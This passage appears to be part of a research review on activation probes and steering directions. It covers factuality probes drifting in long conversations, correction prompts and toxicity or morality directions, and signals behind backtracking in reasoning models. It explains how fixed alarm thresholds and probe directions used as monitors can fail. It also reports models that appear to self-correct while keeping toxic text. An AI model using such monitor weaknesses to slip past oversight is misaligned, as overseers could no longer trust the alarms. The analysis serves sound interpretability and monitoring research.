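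The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts and questions the model had been told to answer wrongly. It reached 0.900 under the shared prompt, compared with 0.668 for a very similar probe trained without those questions. This seems to conflict with the chakra result, because the added questions resemble the opposite-day examples and the model is the same. But von Klinski and colleagues used single replies instead of long conversations, and read the token that ends the reply instead of the answer. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would help show which difference matters.

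The third reading seems to fit the chakra result best. The opposite-day examples separate the true answer from the required one, but not from what the model's current character would sincerely say. A direction that tracks what the character would sincerely say would reverse on chakras, stay the same on the science questions, alternate during the argument and barely change during a story. This is an inference from the pattern, and no experiment here tests it directly.

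Such a test is possible in a short text. Von Klinski and colleagues tell a model that it is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that its reply may agree or disagree with Nora. If a factuality direction gives "13" a higher score than "42", it tracks Nora's belief rather than the correct answer.

Refitting the direction late in the conversation would test the other readings. The refit should use only generic facts, because a probe trained on the chakra questions could learn their answers from the wording. If the new direction differs from the old one and ranks the chakra answers correctly, the direction has moved. If the two are nearly the same and both rank the answers wrongly, either of the other readings could be right.

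Refitting can also mislead. Across 14 versions of one prompt, Jayabahu found AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when refitting the probe each time, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single fixed direction. On a harder task, where the model had to infer the bit, a fixed direction failed, with an AUROC of 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model should step into a group conversation, likewise found that a probe trained on three-line extracts was near chance on complete conversations. Reporting results for both a fixed and a refitted direction is therefore safer.

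### What happens to a fixed alarm threshold

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the factuality score falls below −2, a threshold that works in short texts. The invented scores below show how this threshold could fail later in a conversation.

| Change | True answer | False answer | Margin | Alarm fires on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | 6 | False answers |
| All scores fall by 6 | −3 | −9 | 6 | Both |
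| The direction turns by 60° | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | Neither |
| The scores change places | −3 | 3 | −6 | True answers |

If all scores fall by the same amount, the margin does not change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. Lampinen and colleagues saw some of this effect in the consciousness conversation, where all answers shifted towards the non-factual side. Lowering the threshold would correct for the shift if its size were known. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens removed such shifts by centring the activations for each format and topic, which a monitor cannot do with a single conversation. Their accuracies are therefore little evidence of how well a fixed threshold would perform.

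If the direction has turned, the gap along the old direction shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle, and the alarm needs a new direction or at least a new threshold. If the model's assessment has changed, the score may still reflect that assessment accurately, but the alarm won't go off when the model states a falsehood that it now treats as true. That is acceptable if the alarm is meant to detect lies, but not if it is meant to detect errors. If the direction never measured factuality, changing the threshold won't help, and the remedy is training data in which truth doesn't always occur with the features that usually accompany it.

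A monitor could check for drift by copying the conversation at intervals, appending questions with known answers to the copy, and scoring them. This would catch a general shift or rotation. But generic questions would have missed the reversal in the chakra conversation, where the margin for questions about chakras reversed while the margin for generic questions held steady. Some of the questions therefore have to be about the conversation's topic.

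## Whether correction prompts move a model along a concept direction

In the conversations about chakras and consciousness, the context changed a direction's scores without anyone asking for a change. A user can also request one by telling a model to revise its last answer so that it is less toxic or more moral. These requests are convenient to study because researchers know when the correction happens and which way the score should move. Two groups have measured the change. One argues that correction hardly alters how toxic or biased the activations are, while the other argues that correction works by moving the activations along a concept direction.

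### The superficial hypothesis

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B general instructions to avoid toxicity or stereotypes, without pointing out what was wrong with its answer. In separate tasks, the model completed passages that invite toxic continuations, answered multiple-choice questions about social groups, and chose a pronoun for a person in a sentence.

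For toxicity, the researchers took their direction from a classifier trained on labelled online comments. For bias, they used the activations of ten biased statements without subtracting anything, so their similarity score also depends on the topic and style of those statements. The scores with and without a correction instruction were almost the same in early layers, then separated from about layer 15 in the multiple-choice tasks and layer 23 in the toxicity task. Liu and colleagues think the toxicity task separates later because writing free text is harder than choosing an option, but the different methods of obtaining the directions could also explain it.

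The gap was small even in the later layers. The best score was about 0.98 and the worst 1.03, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower means less toxic. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that moral self-correction is superficial, in that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better output but leaves the immorality in its activations mostly intact.

The model's replies support this better than the scores do. In 87 per cent of 300 sampled cases, the model tended to keep its earlier text and add something harmless to it. In one case it repeated a footballer's description of the opposing team as "a bunch of cowards", then added that many people had found the statement toxic.

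Another argument for the hypothesis is weaker. When the researchers put the correct answer in the instruction, accuracy rose from 0.633 to 1.00, but the activations still did not reach a similarity of −1 with the biased statements, the value the researchers treat as the complete absence of bias. An activation could reach −1 only by pointing exactly away from those statements in every respect, including topic, which no realistic prompt would achieve.

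Although the gaps were small, a classifier could use the similarity scores from the first 28 layers to predict whether a reworded instruction would fix an answer that another wording had left wrong. Its accuracy was 88 to 98 per cent, depending on the kind of bias.

An activation's cosine with a direction can also change very little even when much of the change in the activation lies along that direction. Suppose an activation has length 100, and its component towards non-toxicity rises from −3 to 2. Its cosine with the direction rises only from −0.03 to 0.02, a gap as small as the one in the toxicity task. But if the change in the activation has length 10, its component along the direction is 5, so the cosine between the change and the direction is 5/10, or 0.5.

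### The shift between two replies

In the current version of their study, first posted in May 2025, Lee and colleagues measured the change in six models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks. The tasks were to make a completion less toxic or more toxic, and to make a described action more moral or less moral. As a neutral control, they asked for a more concise version.

Let $a_0$ be the model's first reply and $a_1$ its revision, with $|a_0|$ and $|a_1|$ tokens. The prompt-induced shift at layer $\ell$ is

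$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{|a_1|}\sum_{t \in a_1} h_\ell(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|a_0|}\sum_{t \in a_0} h_\ell(t),$$

where $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at token $t$. The average covers only the tokens of the reply, not those of the instruction.

The prompts had large effects. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the stronger wording of each instruction. The researchers used toxic passages when asking for less toxicity and non-toxic passages when asking for more.

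| Model | Less toxic: first reply | Round 1 | Round 4 | More toxic: first reply | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.035 | 0.840 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.017 | 0.778 | 0.860 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.729 | 0.784 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 0.025 | 0.877 | 0.957 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
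| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.601 | 0.658 |

The first round accounted for 83 to 94 per cent of the total reduction in toxicity and at least 90 per cent of the increase, so Lee and colleagues analyse only the first shift. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that detoxification took about six rounds on average to settle, while multiple-choice answers settled after one. The two results are compatible if a large first improvement is followed by several small ones.

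A revision can receive a very low toxicity score and still describe an assault. In one original passage, the narrator punches someone's temples and then kicks them. The revision keeps the punch but turns the kick into the victims' own panicked reaction, and the score falls from 0.975 to 0.001.

The moral tasks used the same 500 starting situations for both instructions. The average moral score started between 0.85 and 0.92, rose to about 0.99 when the researchers asked for a more moral action, and fell below 0.09 when they asked for a less moral one. The classifier that supplied these scores was only 82 to 85 per cent accurate.

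Lee and colleagues built difference-in-means vectors at every layer to see which way the shifts pointed. They used 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic passages for toxicity, and 512 pairs of moral and immoral actions for morality. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the average shift at the final layer and each layer's vector. The shifts pointed towards the benign end after benign instructions and towards the harmful end after harmful ones across nearly all layers, with the strongest alignment in the last layers.

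### What the alignment can establish

Lee and colleagues compared the alignment with two baselines, a random direction and the original vector with its coordinates shuffled. Each baseline had an average cosine of about 0.001 over 100 draws. These averages are easy to exceed because positive and negative values cancel.

The neutral control is more informative. Asking for a concise version also produces a second, reworded reply later in the conversation, but its shift aligned less with the concept vectors. Revision alone therefore does not explain the alignment. The opposite signs after moral and immoral instructions also support this, since an effect common to all revisions would push the score in the same direction after both.

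The result also held when the researchers rebuilt the toxicity vector from online comments and the morality vector from a separate collection of ethical judgements. The signs still matched the instructions, and the curves stayed clearly separate from the baselines and the neutral control. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of the original texts.

But none of these controls separates the cause of a revision from its wording. Let $m_0$, $m_{+}$ and $m_{-}$ be the mean activations over the first replies, the moral revisions and the immoral ones. Both instructions start from the same situations, so $m_0$ should be about the same for each. The difference between the two shifts is then

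$$(m_{+} - m_0) - (m_{-} - m_0) = m_{+} - m_{-}.$$

The shift is just a difference in means between moral and immoral texts, so we should expect it to align with another such difference, however the texts came about. If a person rewrote the replies and the researchers ran them through the model as if it had written them, the shift might look much the same, even though the model had corrected nothing.

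A related problem is that averaging over the reply can hide toxic text that the model has kept. Suppose every token of a toxic sentence scores −4 towards non-toxicity. If the model repeats the sentence and adds an equally long apology whose tokens each score 4, the average rises from −4 to 0, although the toxic sentence's score has not changed. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in many of Mistral's replies, and checking the score of each token would reveal it.

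Lee and colleagues chose the final layer because it directly determines the next token, but this also makes it harder to rule out that a shift there is mostly a change in vocabulary. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematical reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, where they trained a steering vector at one layer at a time to improve a model's answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector worked largely by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement.

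The same experiments show why comparing a final-layer shift with vectors from other layers is hard to interpret. The change that last-layer steering made to the final activation had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the changes made by earlier steering. The effects of early steering also drifted as they passed through the network, until they were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Vectors from different layers can therefore have a low cosine even when both improve the same behaviour. The consistent signs that Lee and colleagues found suggest that part of the concept direction persists across layers, but comparing each layer's shift with that layer's own vector would be a clearer test.

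### The same words under different instructions

Keeping the reply fixed is a better control for wording. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) generated replies with an instruction to show a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the same replies through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other token by token, much as LAT's function template does. The reply's wording cannot explain the difference because it is the same in both runs. Lee and colleagues could apply this to correction by running each revised reply once after the correction prompt and once after the neutral one.

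The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Adding one vector equally at every token, as most steering methods do, does not reproduce this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the mismatch as

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when there is no steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer pushed the error *above* 1 at that layer. The activations there were less like those under the instruction than if nobody had steered, although the error fell below 1 in later layers.

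A more flexible method, which applied a separate direction at every layer with a strength that depended on the token, came much closer to reproducing the effect of an instruction. From layer 10 onwards, the activations it produced were more similar to those under the instruction than the activations under two equivalent instructions were to each other. It also matched prompting in behaviour. Averaged over three traits, its trait score was 92.5, compared with 91.5 for prompting, when the replies were equally coherent. Adding a difference in means at one layer scored 28.9.

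These results support a version of Lee and colleagues' claim in which an instruction acts along a direction at each layer, but unevenly across tokens. However, for several instructions about the format of a reply, one direction per layer could barely reproduce the change in activations. Correction also differs from these tasks because the model has an earlier answer to revise.

Another way to exclude the reply's wording is to measure the activations before the reply begins. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with two different prompts, such as one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. They read the activation at the last token of the input and looked for a rule that would turn the activation under prompt A into the one under prompt B. The simplest rule adds the same vector $b$ every time,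 while an affine rule also multiplies by a matrix $M$:

$$h_B \approx h_A + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

The constant shift explained the largest share of the change, and putting the shifted activation back into the model moved its answers towards those under prompt B. But an affine rule was needed to come close to the full effect. A constant shift moves every story by the same amount, so it cannot bring sad stories closer together or move them away from happy ones, whereas the affine rule can because its matrix moves different stories by different amounts.

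For correction, a constant shift might represent an instruction to write something inoffensive, but recognising which phrase in a particular answer is offensive would need a change that depends on the answer. Lee and colleagues average the change over hundreds of replies, which keeps only the part that the replies share.

### Steering with the shift

An intervention by Lee and colleagues comes closest to showing a mechanism. They averaged the shift over 200 separate prompts and added it to the activations at every token of a new prompt, with no correction instruction in the context. They did the same with the difference-in-means vectors. Adding the shift reduced toxicity more than the strong correction prompt did in all six models, and increased it more than the prompt did in five. The shift was also better than the difference in means at making actions immoral in five of the six models,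 although neither vector was better in every case.

The shift can therefore change how toxic or moral a reply is. It is less certain that the shift explains correction, partly because the steered model had no earlier answer to correct.

The comparison with prompting is also biased towards steering. For each model and vector, Lee and colleagues plot the strongest effect across all the layers and steering strengths they tried, but they tried only two prompt wordings. The difference-in-means vectors had the same advantage as the shift, so the comparison between those two is fairer. Selecting for the lowest toxicity may also favour damaged text, since a classifier may rate nonsense as non-toxic. This is less of a concern for the increases in toxicity. Lee and colleagues used random directions and a neutral control as comparisons for the alignment, but their baseline for steering was adding no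 vector. Adding the neutral shift at the same layers and strengths would show how much of the effect came from searching over those settings.

Lee and colleagues scaled each vector to a chosen fraction of the typical activation length, so the amount they added may not match the change that a correction prompt causes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that this difference can matter a lot. They gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it, and then tried to restore the behaviour by steering. The vectors that succeeded were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had little effect. Replacing the activation at the same layer with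 one from an unshuffled prompt had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers.

Shih and colleagues tested only two combinations of model and task, neither involving moral correction, and chose both because steering worked well on them. But their result means that strong steering can produce the right behaviour without recreating what the model normally does. A simple check for this would be to add the shift at its natural length.

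They also describe an intervention that does support a claim about mechanism. They trained models to track a changing state by writing it down after every move, then altered the activation representing the current state without altering the text. The models applied the next move to the altered state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model went on to use, rather than pushing the model towards one answer. This test would be hard to repeat for moral correction, which has no comparable rule for what should follow an edit.

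An easier test would be ablation, which means removing the shift while a model follows a correction prompt. Lee and colleagues added the shift but did not remove it in this setting. If the model corrects itself by moving along the toxicity direction, blocking that movement should leave the revised reply about as toxic as the first, while blocking movement along the neutral shift should not. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a model that cannot move along the toxicity direction might be unable to write inoffensive words, whatever led it to revise.

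## Whether a correction direction tracks the decision to correct

A user's request for a correction marks when the correction begins. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning also backtrack on their own, with nothing outside the text to mark the moment. Researchers usually find these moments afterwards by searching for words such as "Wait", then look in the activations for something that led to the backtracking. Several groups have found directions they can steer with to make backtracking more or less frequent. There is much less evidence that any of these directions can be used to tell when an unsteered model is about to backtrack.

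### What "Wait" marks

The quality of a correction direction depends on the examples used to find it, and "Wait" can mark more than one kind of event. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of the word by whether they come before or after the point in a chain of reasoning where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "Wait" tends to introduce a new consideration ("Wait, but in this case"), while afterward it tends to introduce a check of something the model has already settled ("Wait, but let me double-check").

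In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) sampled about 9,400 chains of reasoning from three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). They marked every sentence in which the model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84 to 89 per cent of the chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed more than half of the proposals that did not end the reasoning. When these models backtrack, then, they mostly recheck an answer that they go on to keep, so even a perfect detector of backtracking would mostly flag rechecks rather than corrections.

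In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by suppressing the rechecking. They labelled a paragraph of reasoning as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check", and found a steering direction by taking the difference in mean activations between reflection and other paragraphs at each paragraph's first token. Steering a 14-billion-parameter model away from reflection shortened its reasoning on school maths problems by 43.2 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 95.15 to 95.07 per cent. On harder problems the same steering reduced accuracy from 91.4 to 89.2 per cent, so some of the reflections on those problems were useful.

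The first token of a reflective paragraph is often "Wait", so this direction may partly represent the word. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) has the same problem because it reads the activation at the token that opens the reflection. Finding something that comes before the decision requires reading activations at earlier tokens.

### A direction from the sentence before

Ward and colleagues computed vectors for backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had the model reason through 300 prompts, used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which it backtracked, and subtracted the average activation over all the examples from the average over the labelled ones. They tried a range of token positions before the backtracking began. The most effective vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually the start of the previous sentence, and from around layer 10 of 32.

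Eight tokens before "Wait" is surprisingly early. In the pens example, that token is "Six", the first word of the sentence. The model has not yet written 92, so the activation there cannot contain that mistake. It could reflect an earlier mistake, a difficult problem or a line of reasoning that is going badly. The direction therefore probably doesn't represent the detection of an error in the sentence just finished.

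The comparison with the base model also suggests that the direction does not simply mean "backtrack now". Ward and colleagues extracted a second vector by running the base model over the reasoning model's text, and it had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first. Both vectors induced backtracking in the reasoning model but neither did in the base model, so a poor vector does not explain the failure in the base model. A direction that simply meant "backtrack now" should have had some effect there, since the base model is able to write "Wait". The base model seems to represent something that later training connected to backtracking.

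The researchers also used the logit lens to check whether the direction directly promotes tokens containing "wait" or "but", averaging the results across those tokens. The base model's vector at layer 10 did not boost them significantly. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well. The layer 10 vector therefore doesn't work simply by reaching the output unchanged and raising the logit of "Wait", though layers 11 to 32 could still transform it in a way that makes that word more likely.

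For a layer scan, the most important result is that the direction fails as a probe. Ward and colleagues projected the activations of ordinary, unsteered reasoning onto it and found positive scores throughout the text. Some backtracking occurred where the score was low, and many high scores led to no backtracking. The rarity of backtracking makes this worse, since it occurs in fewer than 2 per cent of sentences. Suppose a probe fires before 90 per cent of the sentences that backtrack and before 30 per cent of the others. With a base rate of 2 per cent, the share of its alarms that are right is

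$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3} \approx 0.06.$$

A direction can cause backtracking and still be a poor predictor of it. Ward and colleagues suggest that their direction is one of several signals the model combines, which would also explain why moderate steering works and weak steering does not. For example, suppose a model backtracks when three signals add up to more than 10, and the signal along this direction is normally between 2 and 4. Adding 8 to it will nearly always trigger backtracking. But its normal value is a poor predictor of whether the total will pass 10, because that depends mostly on the other two signals.

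The steering result also has weaknesses. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often in coherent text, although the effect was much smaller. Some of the extra backtracking under steering might therefore be a general response to disturbance. The researchers also measured success by counting "wait" and "hmm", which is a usable but rough measure. GPT-4o agreed that a sentence containing a keyword was backtracking in 63 per cent of cases without steering, and in only 48 per cent at the highest steering strength they checked. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they judged the keyword to be right about 83 per cent of the time.

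### Confidence as an input

If Ward and colleagues' direction is one signal among several, confidence is an obvious candidate for another. Cheng and colleagues inserted the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after each proposed answer and calculated the expected digit from the model's probabilities. Their confidence direction is the mean activation for high-confidence answers minus the mean for low-confidence ones, measured at the last token of the inserted sentence.

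They compared it with a commitment direction, the difference in means between the last proposal in a chain and earlier ones. A backtracking word follows about half or more of the earlier proposals but at most about 2 per cent of the last ones, so this direction is computed directly from examples with and without backtracking.

The researchers added each direction at a single token at the end of a proposal and measured the probability that a backtracking word would come next. They also added each direction at the end of the confidence sentence and measured the stated confidence. Each effect in the table is the difference between steering one way along the direction and steering the opposite way.

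| Model | Direction | Best layer for backtracking | Effect on probability of backtracking | Effect on stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 23 | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 43 | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 47 | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 51 | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| Distill | Confidence | 46 | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| Distill | Commitment | 46 | 0.814 | 0.56 |

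The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where confidence steers best. Across layers, the confidence direction's effect on backtracking rises to a peak and falls again, while the commitment direction's effect rises later and then stays roughly level. The layers selected for the two directions are far apart in Olmo 3, close together in Qwen 3 and identical in Distill. The researchers used a looser rule for commitment, choosing the earliest layer that came close to the maximum, because the maximum of such a flat curve could fall at an arbitrarily late layer.

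One would expect this pattern if confidence is an input to backtracking and the commitment direction lies nearer the output, since changing an input affects the output but not the reverse. The logit lens supports this reading. In Olmo 3, the ends of the confidence direction correspond to words such as "flawless" and "questionable". One end of the commitment direction corresponds to "However" and "But", and the other to the start of the tag that closes the reasoning.

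Two simpler explanations fit the results less well. The confidence sentence might only reflect how likely the model already was to write "Wait". To test this, Cheng and colleagues built a third direction by contrasting proposals with high and low backtracking probability. It changed backtracking more than the other two, but moved stated confidence by only about 0.4 to 1.1 points. The confidence direction might also track position, since models tend to state more confidence later in a chain. Balancing the positions of the high- and low-confidence examples removed 83 per cent of the difference in position and kept 89 per cent of the effect on backtracking.

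Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) report a similar direction in *The Value Axis*, which they derived without statements of confidence or examples of backtracking. They used Claude to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To compute the direction, they took the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering the rule and subtracted the mean activation before the token that satisfies the rule from the mean activation after it. The direction is meant to represent being on course to succeed.

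In Qwen3-8B, scores along this direction dropped sharply just before backtracking on competition maths problems. Steering towards success made backtracking less common, and steering the other way made it more common. The direction also scored "yes" higher than "no" when the researchers asked whether the model's answer was correct, and the reverse when they asked whether it was incorrect. However, in the contrast, tokens after the rule is satisfied always come later in the paragraph, so the direction may partly represent position. The AUROC of over 0.95 on new rules has the same flaw, because it also comes from classifying tokens as before or after the rule is satisfied. Position does not easily explain the results on maths problems.

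### Confidence in unsteered text

Steering doesn't show whether the model uses its confidence this way without intervention. Cheng and colleagues therefore projected unsteered activations at proposed answers onto the confidence direction. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, the resulting score had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with whether the model stopped at that answer. In Distill the correlation was zero, even though steering changed backtracking more than in the other two models. A larger steering effect therefore doesn't mean that a direction more closely tracks what a model normally does.

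The score correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models, with coefficients between −0.46 and −0.68. This is better than what Ward and colleagues found with their direction, but the task is easier because Cheng and colleagues looked only at sentences that propose an answer, where stopping and backtracking are both likely. Scanning every token would require finding those sentences first.

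Low confidence also does not always lead to backtracking. Models sometimes end with a remark that they have spent long enough and will go with the current answer. If backtracking depended only on a confidence threshold, they would keep reasoning at that point.

Yan and colleagues also attribute reflection to uncertainty, but their evidence is somewhat weaker. They measured how undecided a model was about the next word by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average entropy was 0.734 in paragraphs that came before a reflection and 0.599 in other paragraphs. The gap is 0.38 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. They also used scores along their reflection direction to predict whether the final answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.85 in three models. But they read those scores at the token that ends the reasoning, when the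 activations may just encode how much the model has reflected, which depends on how hard the question is.

### Whose mistake it is

A model can also fail to correct an error that it is able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, the model objects. When the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3", it may simply end its turn. Tsui measures the difference as

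$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer in 60 per cent of cases after a user's error and 21 per cent after its own, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to real mistakes in longer solutions.

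This is good evidence that the models often have the knowledge to correct an error but do not use it, though the figure applies to errors that a researcher inserted. When errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

Tsui then looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the error, the text in the two conditions differs only in whose turn the error is in. Tsui subtracted the mean activation for the user's errors at this token from the mean for the model's own errors to get a conversational-role direction, then moved the activation towards the user side at this token, in layer 13 only. The models corrected more of their own errors as the strength rose from 1 to 3 times the direction. Random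 directions mostly had no such effect, and steering the other way mostly left correction unchanged or reduced it. A direction computed from school maths problems also worked on the other two sets of errors, except where Qwen's blind spot was too small for the effect to show.

The direction may represent something literal about the format. With the direction scaled to 5 times its length, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if the preceding text had been a user's message. The two conditions also differ in what normally comes next, since the model has a whole reply to write after a user's message but could reasonably stop after its own short answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate role from position in the conversation, and claims only that the direction concerns conversational role.

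Appending "Wait" to the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. To test whether the word works through the same direction, Tsui projected the change it causes in the activations onto the role direction, in the units used for steering. The change was equivalent to a steering strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, whereas steering needed a strength of 1 to 3. "Wait" therefore seems to produce corrections while barely moving the activations along the role direction. Tsui's measurement is for layer 13, and the two effects could still converge in later layers. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that after "Wait" appears in its reply, a model tends to continue with the kind of text that follows that word.

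The blind spot also depends on training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 83 to 97 per cent on the three sets of errors. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied, it was 49 per cent on the simplest questions, 13 per cent on school maths and 0.5 per cent on the real mistakes. Conversational role therefore prevents few corrections in that model's longer reasoning, so something else must determine when it backtracks there.

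### What is active before and after a restart

Directions averaged over many examples do not show the order of events within a single correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this order by following individual features over time. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

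The corrections studied came from Llama-3.3-70B answering everyday questions while it was steered towards an unrelated topic. In one case, the model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It restarted in 7.4 per cent of steered replies, and about half of those restarts led to a better answer. Without steering, it did not restart in any of 7,892 replies.

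The researchers lined up 146 successful corrections at the first word of the restart and averaged the activity of two groups of features. The first group contains 26 features, which they found by comparing replies that matched their question with replies to other questions. On average, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary replies. Their activity began to fall before the restart and remained at 2.1 times the ordinary level afterwards. The second group contains features whose labels mention things like apologies and mistakes. Their activity was low during most of the off-topic text, rose as the restart approached and peaked shortly after it began.

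This timing separates a response to bad text from the writing of a correction. But the ordinary replies in the comparison were good on the first attempt, so the figure of 4.4 comes from comparing off-topic text with on-topic text, and most off-topic replies never led to a restart. Linking the features to the decision would require comparing off-topic text that the model went on to correct with off-topic text that it didn't.

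Setting the 26 features to zero reduced the share of replies with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to restarts, although about three quarters of the restarts remained. Roughly half of the features were either more active on good text than on off-topic text or about equally active on both. In a smaller test with new questions, removing these features reduced restarts about as much as removing the others.

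In another control, McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of an off-topic reply and had the model continue it without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model on the same questions. About 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model cannot detect the steering itself. This is compatible with the model registering an error internally, since it would normally get that information from the text it has already written.

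### Changing an answer without words

Researchers can study revision without a "Wait" in the text by using models that reason in vectors. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* uses Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the final layers learned to decode the result after any pass. The probabilities they produce after each pass are therefore what the model would output if it stopped there, which avoids the main weakness of the logit lens.

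The study followed the probabilities of four possible answers over 30 passes on 260 questions. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first gave "fish" the highest probability, then "echinoderm". In 72 per cent of such reversals, the initial answer was the wrong option most similar to the question. The study compares this with 25 per cent for chance. But the reported percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100, so the initial answer was wrong in every reversal. That makes one third a fairer figure for chance, though it is still far below 72 per cent.

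The same correction applies to the 52 per cent of reversals that ended at the right answer. A model that abandons a wrong option and picks at random among the other three will be right a third of the time, so the reversals did better than random switching. The study also reports 34 per cent higher accuracy on questions with a reversal. This is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy on the other questions at about 39 per cent. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

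These reversals are real changes of answer, unlike most of the backtracking that Cheng and colleagues counted, but they do not show that the model detects a mistake. A superficial association might influence the early passes and a slower computation might outweigh it later, without anything in the model representing "fish" as wrong. The model also has no earlier text of its own to reject.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a related model that writes out its reasoning. After 48 tokens, before the model had given an answer, its activations predicted with an AUROC of about 0.76 whether the eventual answer would be right. A classifier using word frequencies in the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.64, and a fine-tuned language model that read the same text did about as well as the activations. Much of the signal could therefore come from how hard the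 question looks. Some of the signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain all of it.

### One correction direction or several

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that the features active just before "Wait" push towards different behaviours, which makes the idea of a single correction direction harder to defend. They broke the layer 15 activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into 32,768 features and estimated how much each one contributed to the probability of "wait" at the token before it. They then studied the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

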